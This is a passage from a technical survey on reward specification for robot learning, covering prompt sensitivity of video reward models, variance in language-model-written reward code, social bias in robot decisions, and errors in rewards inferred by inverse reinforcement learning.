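Models that score videos provide the clearest evidence of prompt sensitivity. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept each robot recording fixed and changed only the wording of the task. In one example, the robot had to pick up a radish and put it in a pink bowl. One wording joined the two steps with "then", and the other began with "After picking radish". A model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for one wording and 5 out of 5 for the other.

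The test used 2,390 recordings with about nine rewordings each, and excluded any rewording that any of three language models judged to differ in meaning. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as failure, and scores of 4 and 5 as success. The table covers rewordings that turn an action into a description of the desired result, or the reverse.

| Model | Recordings judged both a failure and a success | Rewordings that reversed the original verdict |
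|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 5% |
| RoboReward 8B | 11% | 4% |

The first column looks worse partly because one contradiction among several wordings is enough to count. RoboReward may also have an advantage because the recordings come from its developers' benchmark. All the general models in the test are now outdated, but larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more consistent.

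A training run usually keeps one prompt wording throughout. If the model is sensitive to wording, that choice affects its verdicts for the whole run, and the effect doesn't average out as random noise would. Klissarov and colleagues saw this in NetHack, where rewording the prompt determined whether the agent looked for the real Oracle.

Less evidence exists for reward code, and random variation makes it hard to interpret. Wang, Tang and colleagues took five reward functions that Haiku had written for DoorKey from the same prompt and trained five policies on each. Differences between the reward functions accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with a plausible range of 66–100%. Policies from two prompt wordings could therefore differ greatly by chance, unless researchers generate many rewards from each wording.

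The same study removed text descriptions of events, such as picking up a key, from both the prompt and the information available to the reward code. On a second grid-world task, average success rose from 55% to 87%. The researchers suspect that the descriptions had led Haiku to write overly specific rules. Each condition had five runs and results varied widely, so some or all of the gain could be luck.

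### Social bias in decisions and in rewards

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm for social bias in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022). The robot used CLIP to match instructions to blocks with photographs of faces on them. When told to put the "criminal" block in a box, it chose Black men more often than white men, although a photograph can't show whether someone is a criminal. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt and other researchers asked language models for judgements about people that a robot might need to make. In some answers, the models labelled mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy.

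Both studies test decisions, such as which block to pick or whom to trust. Neither tests a reward function.

The bias seems most likely to carry over when the reward is CLIP's own image–text match. If "doctor" matches pictures of men more closely than pictures of women, a robot rewarded for approaching the doctor would get a higher reward for approaching a man. Reward code could introduce bias through terms that treat people differently, for instance by making the robot leave more space around some people than others. An explicit rule about a group would be easier to spot in the code than a variable that correlates with group membership. Most of the robot tasks discussed so far involve no people, so their success rates provide no evidence about this bias.

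*Balancing Act* (2024) comes closer to testing rewards that affect people. It concerns restless bandits, problems in which a planner repeatedly allocates limited help among many recipients whose conditions keep changing. A language model writes a reward that prioritises recipients with certain features, but the reward can also shift benefits along features the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a request to prioritise older people might move help away from poorer people. The paper tries explicitly instructing the model to limit such shifts, and also considers how well each generated reward limits them when choosing among the rewards.

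Researchers could test robot rewards much as Jeung and colleagues tested wording, by keeping the robot's behaviour fixed, changing only the person's appearance or description, and checking whether the reward changes.

### How errors in inferred rewards compare

IRL can also produce much the same faulty drawer reward. Suppose a person operating the arm pauses at the handle for 30 steps to check the camera. An algorithm that treats every action as deliberate may infer a reward for simply being at the handle. In the same kitchen, the robot would probably pause needlessly and then open the drawer, because the demonstrations included both. With a stiffer drawer, holding the handle might yield more reward than pulling it.

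This mistake is harder to find than a line of code that adds 1 point per step. If the reward is a weighted sum of named features, a positive weight on closeness to the handle looks reasonable. The error is in the assumption about the operator, so more recordings of the same careful operator would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. To fix it, someone has to recognise that the pause meant something else, then change the model of the operator or collect different demonstrations.

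Demonstrations have the advantage when the instruction leaves something out. Chu and colleagues replayed 50 human demonstrations of the drawer task and found that the drawer typically ended up 156 mm open, out of a possible 160 mm. Those recordings would have given a learner good evidence for pulling the drawer further than 100 mm.

Narrow data limits this advantage. If every demonstration ends with the drawer almost fully open, the learner can't infer whether 140 mm would have been enough. Demonstrations with no bottle in the way don't show whether to stop for one, and IRL can't learn a reward that depends on the bottle if none of its features represents it. Demonstrations can also fail the benchmark's condition. When Chu and colleagues replayed 50 recordings of a person putting a bottle in a wine rack, only 25 ended in a state that met it.

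Errors in the terms that reward code contains are therefore usually easier to find and fix than wrong inferences in IRL, but omissions are hard to detect in both. One quick check is to calculate the total reward for a few contrasting episodes before training, including one in which the robot waits at the handle. If waiting scores highest, a one-line change to the reward code may be enough to fix it.
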